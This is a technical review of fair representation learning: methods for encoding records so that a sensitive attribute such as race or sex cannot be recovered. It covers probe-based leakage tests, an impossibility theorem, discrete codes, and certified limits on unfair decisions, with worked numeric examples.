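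The comparison may have disadvantaged LFR. Kenfack and colleagues varied its fairness weight but don't mention trying different numbers of prototypes. With Fairlearn's default of two, each person's code amounts to a single number, while FairTFM's internal codes have 192 units. The experiment shows that FairTFM can beat LFR as the toolkit supplies it, but doesn't show whether it would beat LFR with 30 or 50 prototypes.

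### Equality overall or within each outcome

LEACE, FairSplit, FairNVT and the standard version of KINDER all aim to make the groups alike overall. The alternative, class-conditional invariance, is to make them alike among people with the same outcome.

Ravfogel and colleagues bring INLP closer to making S independent of the embedding given Y by training each round's classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession. An optional version of KINDER keeps a separate average for every combination of S and Y. Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one that is independent of S given Y, but their adversary doesn't receive Y, so their training favours overall equality instead.

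He and colleagues adapted LEACE to remove the differences between the groups' averages within each outcome. They tested the original and adapted versions on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where Y was a collapsed lung and S was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

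| AUC | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Attacker who knows the diagnosis, chest tube | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Attacker who does not, chest tube | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

When an attacker knows the diagnosis, the AUC compares only patients with the same diagnosis. By that measure, the adapted version hid the tube as well as ordinary LEACE did. It also kept much more of the information that a linear classifier needs to detect a collapsed lung. An attacker who did not know the diagnosis did better against the adapted version, because the embedding still revealed the diagnosis, which is strong evidence of a tube.

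## Tests of whether the attribute can still be recovered

A producer can check whether a finished code hides S by training a probe to predict S from some people's codes and testing it on other people's. If the probe clearly beats chance, the code still contains information about S. If it doesn't, a different probe may still be able to recover S.

In small samples, a probe can beat chance by luck. With 400 people in the test set, split into two equal groups, random guessing gives an accuracy between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so 54% would be no evidence of a leak.

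The result also depends on the choice of probe. Linear probes miss nonlinear leaks, as they did with LFR's assignment vectors, and Gupta and colleagues found that predicting S from the code can make an unfair code look fair. Careful tests therefore use several kinds of probe, such as logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. They also use exactly the data the bank will receive, because results from one random draw per person are weak evidence of how well a bank could recover S from the means.

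### Fair decisions on a leaky code

Measuring the fairness of a bank's decisions is no substitute for a probe. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay. The code has two on/off units, one that records the applicant's group and one that records whether the applicant will repay. Three banks use this code in different ways:

| Bank's rule | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Gap | Accuracy |
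|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the repayment unit | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100% |
| Follow the repayment unit for a random fifth of applicants and toss a coin for the rest | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 60% |
| Approve everyone in group 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 60% |

The second bank looks nearly fair only because its classifier is poor. When S and Y are correlated, a weak classifier of Y treats the groups roughly equally. Cerrato and colleagues use this effect to explain how a method can pass tests of whether its decisions are fair even though its code still contains S.

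A good classifier can also have a small gap on a code that reveals S if it makes little use of S. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained networks with DANN's gradient reversal to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. The parity gap between men and women was about 7 points and the AUC for the diagnosis was 0.84, but a probe predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.95. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), the method with the smallest fairness gaps applied its fairness training only to the network's output, and another method's code better hid people's demographic group from a linear probe.

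### An early warning from text

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's own score can be misleading. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of emojis they had deleted from the tweet or whether the tweet mentioned another user. S was the author's race, gender or age. They used the tweet's dialect, African-American or Standard American English, as a stand-in for race, so S was unusually easy to predict from the words in that case. Both values of Y were equally common, as were both values of S, so chance accuracy was 50%.

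Elazar and Goldberg used gradient reversal to train an encoder against an adversary that predicted S. They then fixed the encoder and trained a new probe, the attacker, with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same tweets. When the task was sentiment prediction and S was race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but the attacker's was 56.0%.

| Y | S | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
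|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, though very little for gender and age. An accuracy of 63.1% still allows a gap of 26 percentage points. One likely reason the two classifiers differ is that the attacker learns from a fixed code, while the adversary must keep adjusting to a code that changes throughout training.

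Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets their attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words. They suggest that the encoder had received too few updates on these words to remove their association with one group.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. For sentiment and race, five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. Enlarging the adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 did not help on this task. The attacker also reached 59.7% on a fresh set of tweets from the same collection, so the leak extended beyond the tweets used in the first test.

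A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned the results for gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). The original data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, and a random split can put tweets by the same person in both the training and test sets. Barrett and colleagues made a new test set from users the probe had not seen. After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy on this set was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still significantly above chance.

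The probes mostly failed on other collections. Accuracy for gender was between 48% and 53% on two new sets of tweets and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Accuracy for age was about 50% on reviews and social media but 55% on blogs. Probes did about as badly on codes from networks trained without an adversary, so adversarial training can't explain the failure. The probes had apparently learned patterns specific to the original sample.

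This matters to a bureau because its customers will use the codes to judge new applicants. A leak that exists only among the people in the training data does not help a bank discriminate against anyone else. However, the reply did not retest race, and Elazar and Goldberg's main warning, that the adversary's score during training is not evidence that S is gone, still applies. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions also became less accurate during training, but a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the sensitive attributes.

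### Eight methods and six datasets

Cerrato and colleagues replaced the hand-picked probe with automated machine learning (AutoML), which tries many kinds of classifier, preprocessing and settings and keeps the best combination. They ran eight methods on six datasets: Adult, German credit, a bank's marketing records, US census records from Alaska and from Hawaii, and COMPAS, which records whether people who had been arrested were charged with another crime within two years. They chose the Alaska and Hawaii data because AutoML predicted race from the original columns much better than a linear model did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

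Each method minimised a loss of the form

(1 − γ) × loss on Y + γ × fairness loss,

where γ sets the weight on fairness. For each method and dataset, Cerrato and colleagues made 15 random splits into training and test data. On each split they tried 100 combinations of the method's other settings with threefold cross-validation, then retrained the best combination at 11 values of γ from 0 to 1. That comes to about 225,000 model fits. AutoML then searched for the best predictor of S from each set of codes. They report 110,000 AutoML fits. The design implies only 7,920 separate searches, so this figure presumably counts the individual classifiers, about 14 per search.

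| Method | How it hides S | Values in the code | Could AutoML still predict S at high γ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | balances average assignments | exact, continuous | often |
| DebiasClassifier | adversary with gradient reversal | exact, continuous | often |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | exact, continuous | often |
| NVP | collects S in one unit of an invertible network and sets that unit to zero | exact, continuous | often |
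| Variational fair autoencoder | gives S to the decoder, MMD penalty | noisy, continuous | close to chance |
| ICVAE, the method of Moyer and colleagues | bound on mutual information | noisy, continuous | close to chance |
| BinaryMI | penalty on the mutual information between on/off units and S | noisy, discrete | close to chance |
| DetBinaryMI | the same penalty without random draws | discrete | close to chance |

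The decisions barely reflected this difference. On most datasets, the methods had similar combinations of accuracy and fairness, and a higher γ generally made the decisions fairer. On COMPAS, DebiasClassifier had the best combination, but AutoML could still predict ethnicity from its codes.

DetBinaryMI is the most informative of the eight because it differs from BinaryMI mainly in having no random draws. Recovery of the attribute from its representations also approached chance, so noise is not essential if the units have only a few possible values.

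Cerrato and colleagues read the 2013 LFR paper as describing a discrete, random code, but the AIF360 version they used returned the same continuous values every time. Their experiment therefore doesn't test LFR with a sampled cluster label.

Cerrato and colleagues chose the settings for accuracy on Y with γ = 0 and then changed only γ, which weakens the experiment. A bureau mainly concerned with hiding S would choose the settings for that purpose, and the deterministic methods might then leak less. Reaching chance at γ = 1 is also a modest result, because the loss on Y no longer counts, so a code that is the same for everyone would be ideal.

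### The impossibility theorem and its gap

Cerrato and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the leaks. Their theorem concerns deterministic networks with a one-to-one activation function, which never turns two different inputs into the same output. Examples are tanh and the sigmoid. For every layer Zⁱ of such a network, the theorem states that

I(Zⁱ; S) = I(X; S).

In other words, no layer can remove any information about S. The proof assumes that different records always get different codes, even if the layer has fewer units than the record has columns. X and Z then determine each other, so H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z, S) = H(X, S). Since

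I(Z; S) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z, S),

replacing Z by X changes nothing.

A one-to-one activation function does not guarantee that the assumption holds. A layer computes σ(Ax + b), where A contains the weights and σ is the activation function. If σ is one-to-one, different values of Ax + b stay different, but two different records may already have the same value of Ax + b.

Suppose a record has two independent yes/no columns, B and S, and the layer has a single unit:

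z = tanh(B + wS).

If w = 0, the layer does not use S, so z contains no information about it, although X contains a full bit. The network is still deterministic and tanh is still one-to-one, so the theorem as stated is false. It becomes true if the whole layer is also required to be one-to-one on the data.

That condition usually holds for records made of discrete values. In the example, two records share a code only if w is exactly 0, 1 or −1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of taking any of these values. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar result for transformers, the networks behind most language models. If the starting weights are chosen at random, different texts get different codes with probability one, even after any finite number of ordinary training steps.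 They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same code.

Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as a model in which someone has deliberately given two words the same embedding. Their proof covers the usual loss for language models, not one that penalises information about S. Still, the proof supports reading Cerrato and colleagues' theorem as a claim about typical weights. Training that hides S may push w towards zero without making it exactly zero.

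With continuous columns, the theorem can fail even for typical weights. Let B be normally distributed savings with standard deviation 1, and let z = B + 0.001S. An applicant from group 0 with savings of 0.001 gets the same code as one from group 1 with savings of 0. The variation in savings hides S almost completely, and the largest possible gap is 0.04 percentage points. Everyone in a finite dataset may still have a unique code, but this does not help a bank recognise a new applicant's group.

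The theorem does not fully explain the experiment either. NVP isn't one-to-one, because it sets one unit to zero, but it still leaked information about S. Cerrato and colleagues also tried DebiasClassifier with ReLU activation, which turns every negative input into zero and so falls outside the theorem, but this version did not consistently remove S either. They also point out that a probe may do worse on a code that contains all the original information, because records from different groups can end up too close together for the probe to separate.

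### How noise, rounding and clusters help

If B is a yes/no column again and z = B + 0.001S, the applicants have four possible codes: 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001. A bank that knows the exact code can always tell which group an applicant belongs to. The bureau can prevent this in several ways:

| What the bureau releases | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| The exact code | 100 points |
| The code rounded to two decimals | 0 |
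| The code plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.4 points |
| The nearest of two prototypes, at 0 and 1 | 0 |

Computers round numbers anyway, though usually much more finely. In common 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so larger inputs become indistinguishable.

None of these steps removes S automatically. If the weight on S is 0.6 instead of 0.001, the codes are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1.6, and rounding to two decimals changes nothing. Assigning each code to the nearest prototype puts all of group 1 but only half of group 0 at prototype 1, which allows a gap of 50 points. The encoder still has to learn to bring the groups together, and noise or rounding then hides the small differences that remain.

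The example also shows why mutual information is hard to minimise directly for an exact code of discrete records. The mutual information is one bit whether w is 0.6 or 0.001, and drops to zero only when w reaches zero. Because the slope between 0.6 and 0.001 is zero, training that follows the slope does not favour the smaller value. With noise, the mutual information falls smoothly as w shrinks.

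### Newer tests

Parikh and colleagues repeated much of this comparison in 2026 and say that their results support those of Cerrato and colleagues. On the chest X-rays, they tried 51 configurations of removal methods and controls, with fluid in the lungs as Y and sex as S. The table shows the range over each method's settings:

| Method | AUC on the diagnosis | Probe's AUC on sex |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.840 | 0.961 |
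| LFR | 0.834–0.836 | 0.610–0.758 |
| Random Fourier features, then LEACE | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| MMD penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Variational code with MMD penalty, one draw | 0.804–0.806 | 0.502–0.536 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |

LFR kept nearly all the diagnostic accuracy but leaked information about sex at every setting. The variational code hid sex well from the probe when the producer released one random draw per image, but failed to hide it when the producer released the means or repeated draws.

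Linear probes performed close to chance on the second method in the table, LEACE on random features, but nonlinear probes could still predict sex. This weakens the more encouraging result of Kenfack and colleagues, who used only linear probes to test their fair foundation model for tables. Their adversary clearly removed some information about S, since the probe's AUC on S was 0.542 with fairness training and 0.746 for the same kind of network without it.

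However, exact continuous codes do not always leak the attribute. Obliviator reduced recovery of the attribute to chance without noise or rounding, though its diagnostic AUC fell by more than 0.08. The MMD penalty passed the test at one setting, which reduced the code to two numbers. Each configuration was trained only once, on one task, so little can be concluded from small differences between methods.

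Fair normalizing flows hid the attribute better in tables than in images. Parikh and colleagues used the version for categorical records, which produces discrete codes, on five tabular datasets. The best of several probes predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.63 to 0.93 on codes from ordinary training. The continuous version for X-rays still leaked the attribute at all six settings, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.85. Discrete codes may account for part of the difference, but the tables also had few columns, which makes the groups much easier to match.

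### Exact codes and localised codes

In these tests, whether a code leaked S depended more on whether its values were exact and continuous than on whether it was localised or distributed. LFR's assignment vector is localised by the usual classification, yet it leaked S like the distributed codes of DebiasClassifier. BinaryMI's on/off units form a distributed code, but S was about as hard to recover from them as from the noisy codes of the variational fair autoencoder.

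The same method can produce noisy or exact representations, depending on what the producer releases. The 2015 comparison used noisy draws from the variational fair autoencoder but exact vectors from LFR, so it can't separate the effect of noise from that of a distributed code. Separating them would also require probing LFR's sampled labels and the autoencoder's means, which neither Louizos and colleagues nor Cerrato and colleagues report doing.

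## Discrete codes and provable limits on unfairness

No probe can prove that a code hides S, but a producer that uses only a few codes can find the best predictor of S by counting how many people with each value of S receive each code.

Suppose the bureau puts each applicant in one of two cells. Cell A contains 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and cell B contains everyone else. The best predictor of group membership assigns cell A to group 0 and cell B to group 1. It is correct for 60% of each group, so its balanced accuracy is 0.6. By the total variation bound, no classifier's gap can exceed 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A bank that approves only the applicants in cell A has exactly this gap.

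These percentages describe the whole population, but the bureau has only a sample. FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders), a method by Jovanović and colleagues, uses counts from a sample to compute a certificate. They set five conditions for a practical certificate. It must hold with a stated probability, account for a finite sample, assume nothing about the distribution of the data, cover every classifier a bank might use, and give a figure below 100 points on real data. They say no earlier method met all five.

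### From counts to a certificate

Let p(zᵢ) be the share of all applicants in cell i, qᵢ(s) the share of that cell's members who belong to group s, and q(s) that group's share of the population. The balanced accuracy of the best predictor is

Σᵢ p(zᵢ) × max[qᵢ(0) / (2q(0)), qᵢ(1) / (2q(1))].

In the example, with equally large groups, this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The formula has three unknown quantities, and the producer estimates each from a different part of its data:

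1. **The size of each group.** The producer counts the groups in the training records and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion that is valid for any sample size. It uses the low end of the interval for each group, which makes the result larger. The encoder has already used these records, but this does no harm because training cannot change how many people belong to each group.
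2. **The mix within each cell.** The producer counts the groups in each cell among validation records that played no part in training. It computes another Clopper–Pearson interval for each cell and takes the worst case, which gives an upper limit tᵢ on the cell's contribution.
3. **The size of each cell.** The producer averages tᵢ over n test records and adds a margin of (b − a)√(ln(1/ε)/(2n)), where a and b are the smallest and largest tᵢ and ε is the permitted probability of error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true mean.

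Jovanović and colleagues allow a total error probability of 5%. They allot 0.5% each to the first and third steps and 4% to the second, which they must divide among all the cells. The probability that any step fails is at most the sum of these, so the certificate holds with at least 95% confidence.

For the two cells, the calculation gives these certificates:

| Training records | Validation records per cell | Certificate | True maximum gap |
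|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The third step adds nothing here because both cells have the same limit tᵢ. With 1,000 training records, more than half of the certificate is an allowance for sampling error.

The 95% confidence applies to one encoder. If a producer computes certificates for 200 encoders on the same records and publishes the lowest, that certificate is likely to be low partly by chance, and the confidence is lower than 95% unless the producer divides the 5% chance of error among all 200. The certificate also covers only the population the records came from. If different people apply next year, the mix within each cell may change.

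The producer can certify other criteria by the same counting method. For equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay, the producer counts only those people. For more than two groups, it repeats the procedure for each pair and divides the error probability among the pairs.

### A decision tree as the encoder

The certificate works for any encoder with a finite list of codes, but it doesn't make the encoder fair. FARE uses a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of questions such as "are savings above 2?". Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same code, which contains the median or most common value of each column among the training records in that leaf. The code is localised because it only identifies one leaf.

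An ordinary classification tree chooses questions that separate people who repay from people who don't. It measures how mixed a leaf is by the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share who repay. The impurity is 0 if everyone has the same outcome and 0.5 for an even mixture. FARE also wants each leaf to contain an even mixture of the groups, so it minimises

(1 − γ) × Gini(Y) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(S)),

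where γ sets the weight on fairness.

Suppose half of the applicants repay and half belong to group 1. The tree can choose between two questions, each of which divides the applicants into two equal leaves:

| Question | Share who repay in each leaf | Share from group 1 in each leaf | Gini(Y) | Gini(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 80%, 20% | 70%, 30% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Years in current job | 70%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |

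Savings predict repayment better than the job does, but they also reveal more about the group. The tree splits on savings if γ is below about 0.56 and on the job if γ is higher.

For columns with many categories, such as occupation, FARE sorts the categories, for instance by the share of people with a positive outcome, and considers every way to cut the sorted list in two. It also tries orderings that take the share of each group into account. If each question could separate only one category from the rest, the tree would need many leaves, which would make the certificate loose.

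The tree needs S and Y for training, but it can encode a new applicant from X alone. A regulator can also read the tree. For example, one leaf of a six-leaf tree contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. That tree had a gap of only 0.5 points, but its accuracy of 75.1% was well below that of larger trees.

### What the certificates looked like

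Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on Heritage Health and on two newer census datasets, one for California and one for the whole United States. FARE's balance of accuracy and fairness was similar to or better than that of the neural methods they compared it with, including fair normalizing flows and the methods of Moyer and Gupta. FARE's certificates were often close to the gaps these methods showed in tests with a single classifier.

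The most accurate FARE encoder was up to 1.5% less accurate than a classifier on the original records. Doubling the number of records by adding a second year of census data left this difference almost unchanged, so it seems to come from the restriction to a finite list of codes. FARE took 3 seconds to train on the California data, while the neural methods took 19 to 57 minutes.

On Heritage Health, a classifier trained on one encoder's codes had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, against a certified limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, including random forests, logistic regressions and larger neural networks. Half were trained to predict the target and half to be as unfair as possible. Some of the ordinary classifiers had wider gaps than the first, and those trained to be unfair had even wider ones, but every gap stayed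 below 39.1 points. Testing only the first classifier would therefore have underestimated how unfair a classifier using these codes could be.

However, a certified limit of 39 points permits a great deal of discrimination. A bank could approve 70% of one group and 31% of the other without exceeding it.

They also certified an encoder based on k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of k cluster centres, with between 2 and 500 clusters on the California data. The procedure worked unchanged, but both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse than FARE's, because k-means ignores S when it forms the clusters.

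### Certificates for tasks the producer did not foresee

The certificate covers any target a bank may want to predict, but the codes may not be useful for predicting it. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a producer replaces each code with a classifier's yes/no prediction of the original target. Accuracy and fairness on that target stay the same, so a test that uses only that target cannot detect the change. The result is also very easy to certify, since only four fixed classifiers are possible: approve everyone, nobody, only the people with a "yes", or only those with a "no". But a bank that wants to predict a different target loses almost all the information in the record.

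Jovanović and colleagues had tested FARE on five conditions in Heritage Health that were not the training target. For each condition, they looked for the most accurate classifier with a measured gap of at most 20 points, and then at most 5:

| Condition to predict | Accuracy, gap up to 20 points | Certificate | Accuracy, gap up to 5 points | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 79.3% | 73 points | 78.7% | 57 points |
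| Neurological | 73.2% | 72 points | 72.1% | 43 points |
| Joints and spine | 74.4% | 55 points | 69.5% | 12 points |
| Metabolic | 69.8% | 48 points | 66.1% | 12 points |
| Miscellaneous | 67.4% | 48 points | 63.0% | 12 points |

The certificates are far above the measured gaps, partly because they include an allowance for sampling error. They also have to hold for adversarial classifiers. A classifier that predicts heart disease may make little use of age, while an adversarial classifier on the same codes could use all the information they contain about it.

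The codes with the much better certificates, of 12 points, were hardly useful. In Pouget and colleagues' version of Heritage Health, always predicting the more common answer is right 67.9% of the time for joints and spine, 65.1% for metabolic conditions and 61.9% for the miscellaneous ones. If the shares are similar in both versions, FARE's codes improved on this by less than two points. Among the methods Pouget and colleagues tested, those that relied more on reconstructing the record than on one target transferred better. FARE has no reconstruction term, and chooses its tree's questions only by how well they separate Y and mix S.

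### Whether LFR could have a certificate

Jovanović and colleagues write that LFR is incompatible with their scheme because it maps records to prototypes probabilistically, whereas they define a restricted encoder as one that gives each record a fixed code. LFR is incompatible under that definition, and also when its users release the assignment vector, as they normally do, because the vector can take far too many values to count.

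But the three steps of the certificate require only independent pairs of a code and a group, with codes from a finite list, so the code need not be fixed. A cluster label that the bureau samples once per person and stores meets this requirement. The random draw is just another reason two people may have different codes. The nearest prototype would also qualify, though LFR's training balances the sampled labels, not the nearest prototypes.

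The certificate would be fairly loose on a dataset the size of Adult. Suppose the bureau divides the 45,222 records into three equal parts and uses ten equally common labels. Even if the labels had the same distribution among men and women, the certificate would be about 15 points. The original LFR experiment on Adult implied a maximum gap of about 1.4 points for ten sampled labels, but that figure did not account for sampling error.

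A finite code can hide S perfectly in theory. Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, study codes that contain no information about S and only a limited amount about X. Suppose again that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay, and that the groups are equally large. Three codes are enough:

| Code | Share of each group | Who repays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | everyone |
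| B | 20% | group 0 only |
| C | 40% | nobody |

Each code is equally common in both groups, so no bank can produce a gap, and the code contains 0.8 bits about repayment out of a possible 1. Zamani and colleagues prove that no perfectly fair code can contain more than H(Y | S) bits about repayment, which is 0.97 here. Their constructions assume that the producer knows the joint distribution of S, X and Y, and in general the encoder may take all three as input. A bureau cannot use Y to encode new applicants, because it doesn't yet know whether they will repay.

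### Codes with several discrete units

A discrete code can also be distributed. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) introduced BinaryMI, whose codes revealed almost nothing about S in the 2024 leakage test. One layer of the network consists of on/off units. Each unit computes a probability with a sigmoid and switches on with that probability. The code is the pattern of units that are on.

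The information a single unit gives about S is the uncertainty about whether the unit is on, minus the average uncertainty that remains once the group is known. If a unit is on for 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and the groups are equally large, this is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits.

Cerrato and colleagues use this in two ways. One version, BinaryBernoulli, penalises the sum of the information each unit carries about the group. They claim to prove that this sum is never less than the information in the whole layer, but the claim is false. In the earlier example of two units that match in group 0 and differ in group 1, the sum is zero although the pair reveals the group. They assume in the proof that a certain difference between two correlation terms is never negative, but in this example it is −1 bit.

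The other version, BinaryMI, counts how often each whole pattern occurs in each group, so it can detect such combinations. On COMPAS and Adult, it balanced accuracy and fairness better than the variational fair autoencoder and an adversarial method. A random forest with 1,000 trees also predicted S less accurately from its codes. BinaryBernoulli hid S well on Adult and on bank marketing data, but less well on COMPAS, which is consistent with leaks through combinations of units.

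In both versions, measured fairness changes reasonably predictably with the weight placed on it. For BinaryBernoulli on COMPAS, the correlation between the two was 0.92, compared with −0.17 for the variational fair autoencoder. This makes it easier for a producer to choose a compromise, but it doesn't prove any limit on unfairness.

### Why counting fails as the number of codes grows

Each on/off unit doubles the number of possible patterns. The best BinaryMI network for Adult had layers of 50 units, which allow about 10¹⁵ patterns, and it trained on batches of 228 people. Most patterns therefore never occur in a batch, and many that do may occur only once. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units. They suggest drawing several patterns per person to improve the estimate, which would reduce the error from random draws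 but not the error from having only 228 people.

Counting then exaggerates the difference between the groups. Suppose a code has ten units, all 1,024 patterns are equally likely in both groups, and the producer has 500 people from each group. The true total variation distance is zero, but the distance calculated from the counts would average about 0.68, because most of the patterns that appear in the sample would appear in only one group. A FARE-style certificate would exceed 100 points, because one or two people provide almost no information about the mix within a cell.

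Even for trees, more leaves make the certificate looser. Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of leaves at a setting that favours accuracy:

| Maximum leaves | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 points | 13.8 points |
| 8 | 80.2% | 8.0 points | 16.3 points |
| 20 | 81.0% | 6.2 points | 22.9 points |
| 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

The measured gap fell while the certificate more than doubled. Smaller leaves have wider confidence intervals, but they also give a hostile bank more ways to tell the groups apart, so some of the increase in the certificate may reflect a real rise in risk.

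*Fair Representations by Compression* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2021) estimates the entropy of a code bit by bit instead of counting whole patterns. The encoder rounds each unit to 0 or 1, and a second network predicts each bit from the bits before it. A ten-bit code then needs ten predictions instead of 1,024 counts. If the network gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 each time, the estimated entropy of the whole code is about 1.5 bits. On average, this estimate is never too low, because a poor predictor makes the bits look less predictable than they are.

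Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of this entropy. The decoder also receives S, as in the information bound of Moyer and colleagues, but here the code has no noise, so its entropy equals the information it contains about X. The encoder and the predictor are both trained to reduce the estimated entropy, whereas an adversary is trained against the encoder. Gitiaux and Rangwala report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than with noisy continuous codes.

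However, the entropy doesn't give a useful certificate, because a code with 1.5 bits could still contain the one bit that identifies the group. Gitiaux and Rangwala therefore test their codes with probes, which have their usual limits.

### Vector-quantised codes

Vector quantisation is another way to build distributed discrete codes. The encoder turns a record into several vectors, and the method replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. The entry's number is a token. One token from a codebook of 64 entries is a cluster label, much like the nearest prototype. Eight tokens from the same codebook allow 64⁸ combinations, about 280 trillion, which is too many for a producer to count.

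Xie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy for Fairness*, limit the leak in such codes by changing tokens at random. In the version for discrete codes, each of d tokens keeps its value with probability

e^(ε/d) / (e^(ε/d) + k − 1),

where k is the size of the codebook and ε is called the privacy budget. Otherwise, one of the other k − 1 tokens takes its place. This makes the code locally differentially private. For any two people and any set of codes, the probability that the first person's code is in the set is at most e^ε times the same probability for the second person.

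Xie and colleagues prove that such a code contains at most ε nats of information about X, and therefore about S. The same condition also leads directly to a limit on the gap. What holds for every pair of people also holds for the averages of the two groups, both for a set of codes and for all the codes outside it. Hence

gap ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

This limit needs no counting and holds with certainty for every population, however many codes there are. The price is severe, as an example with two tokens and a codebook of eight entries shows:

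| Privacy budget ε | Limit on the gap | Chance that a token keeps its value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 points | 14% |
| 2 | 76 points | 28% |
| 10 | over 99.9 points | 95% |

A token chosen completely at random would be correct 12.5% of the time, so a limit of 10 points leaves almost nothing for the bank to use. The method has to make every pair of people hard to distinguish, including two people from the same group. Xie and colleagues reduce the leak further by training the code to contain as much as possible about X once S is known, which uses up the privacy budget on information other than S. But the size of this further reduction depends on the data, so the producer has to estimate it and can't guarantee it. The limit also assumes one draw per person, since a second draw doubles the budget.

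*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) uses vector-quantised codes differently, to generate artificial records that a producer could release instead of real ones. The first stage learns to encode each record as several tokens and to rebuild it from those tokens and S. This stage has no fairness term. The second stage is a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy data into realistic data step by step. To generate a record, the method picks one of the two values of S with equal probability, draws random tokens, decodes them and refines the result with the diffusion model.

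The coin toss only makes the two groups equally large, although Nagesh and colleagues state that it enforces demographic parity by construction. If 30% of women and 60% of men in the real data have a high income, a model that imitates each group faithfully will generate equal numbers of women and men, but 30% of the women and 60% of the men will still have a high income. Their formula for the remaining gap is the difference between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups, a difference the coin toss doesn't change.

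The method offers no certificate, and its results also fall short of parity. Nagesh and colleagues trained classifiers on the artificial records and tested them on real people from Adult, COMPAS and the bank marketing data. On average, the less favoured group's positive rate was 70% of the other group's. This was 47% better than the closest competing method, but AUC was about 15 points lower than with the strongest methods, so some of the improvement may come from poorer classifiers.

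### High confidence for continuous codes

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, take the opposite route. They keep continuous, distributed codes and apply the statistics to a single adversary instead of a list of cells. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of failure, δ. (This ε has nothing to do with the privacy budget.) Their method, FRG, then has three stages:

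1. **Find a candidate.** FRG trains a variational autoencoder on most of the data, under the constraint that an estimated upper limit on the gap stays below ε. The autoencoder's adversary takes between one and ten training steps after each change to the encoder. Because repeated use of the same data makes the estimate too optimistic, FRG can multiply it by a safety factor.
2. **Train an adversary.** FRG fixes the encoder and trains an adversary to predict S from its codes.
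3. **Test on new people.** FRG applies the adversary to records that neither of the first two stages used. If the upper confidence limit on the adversary's gap is at most ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

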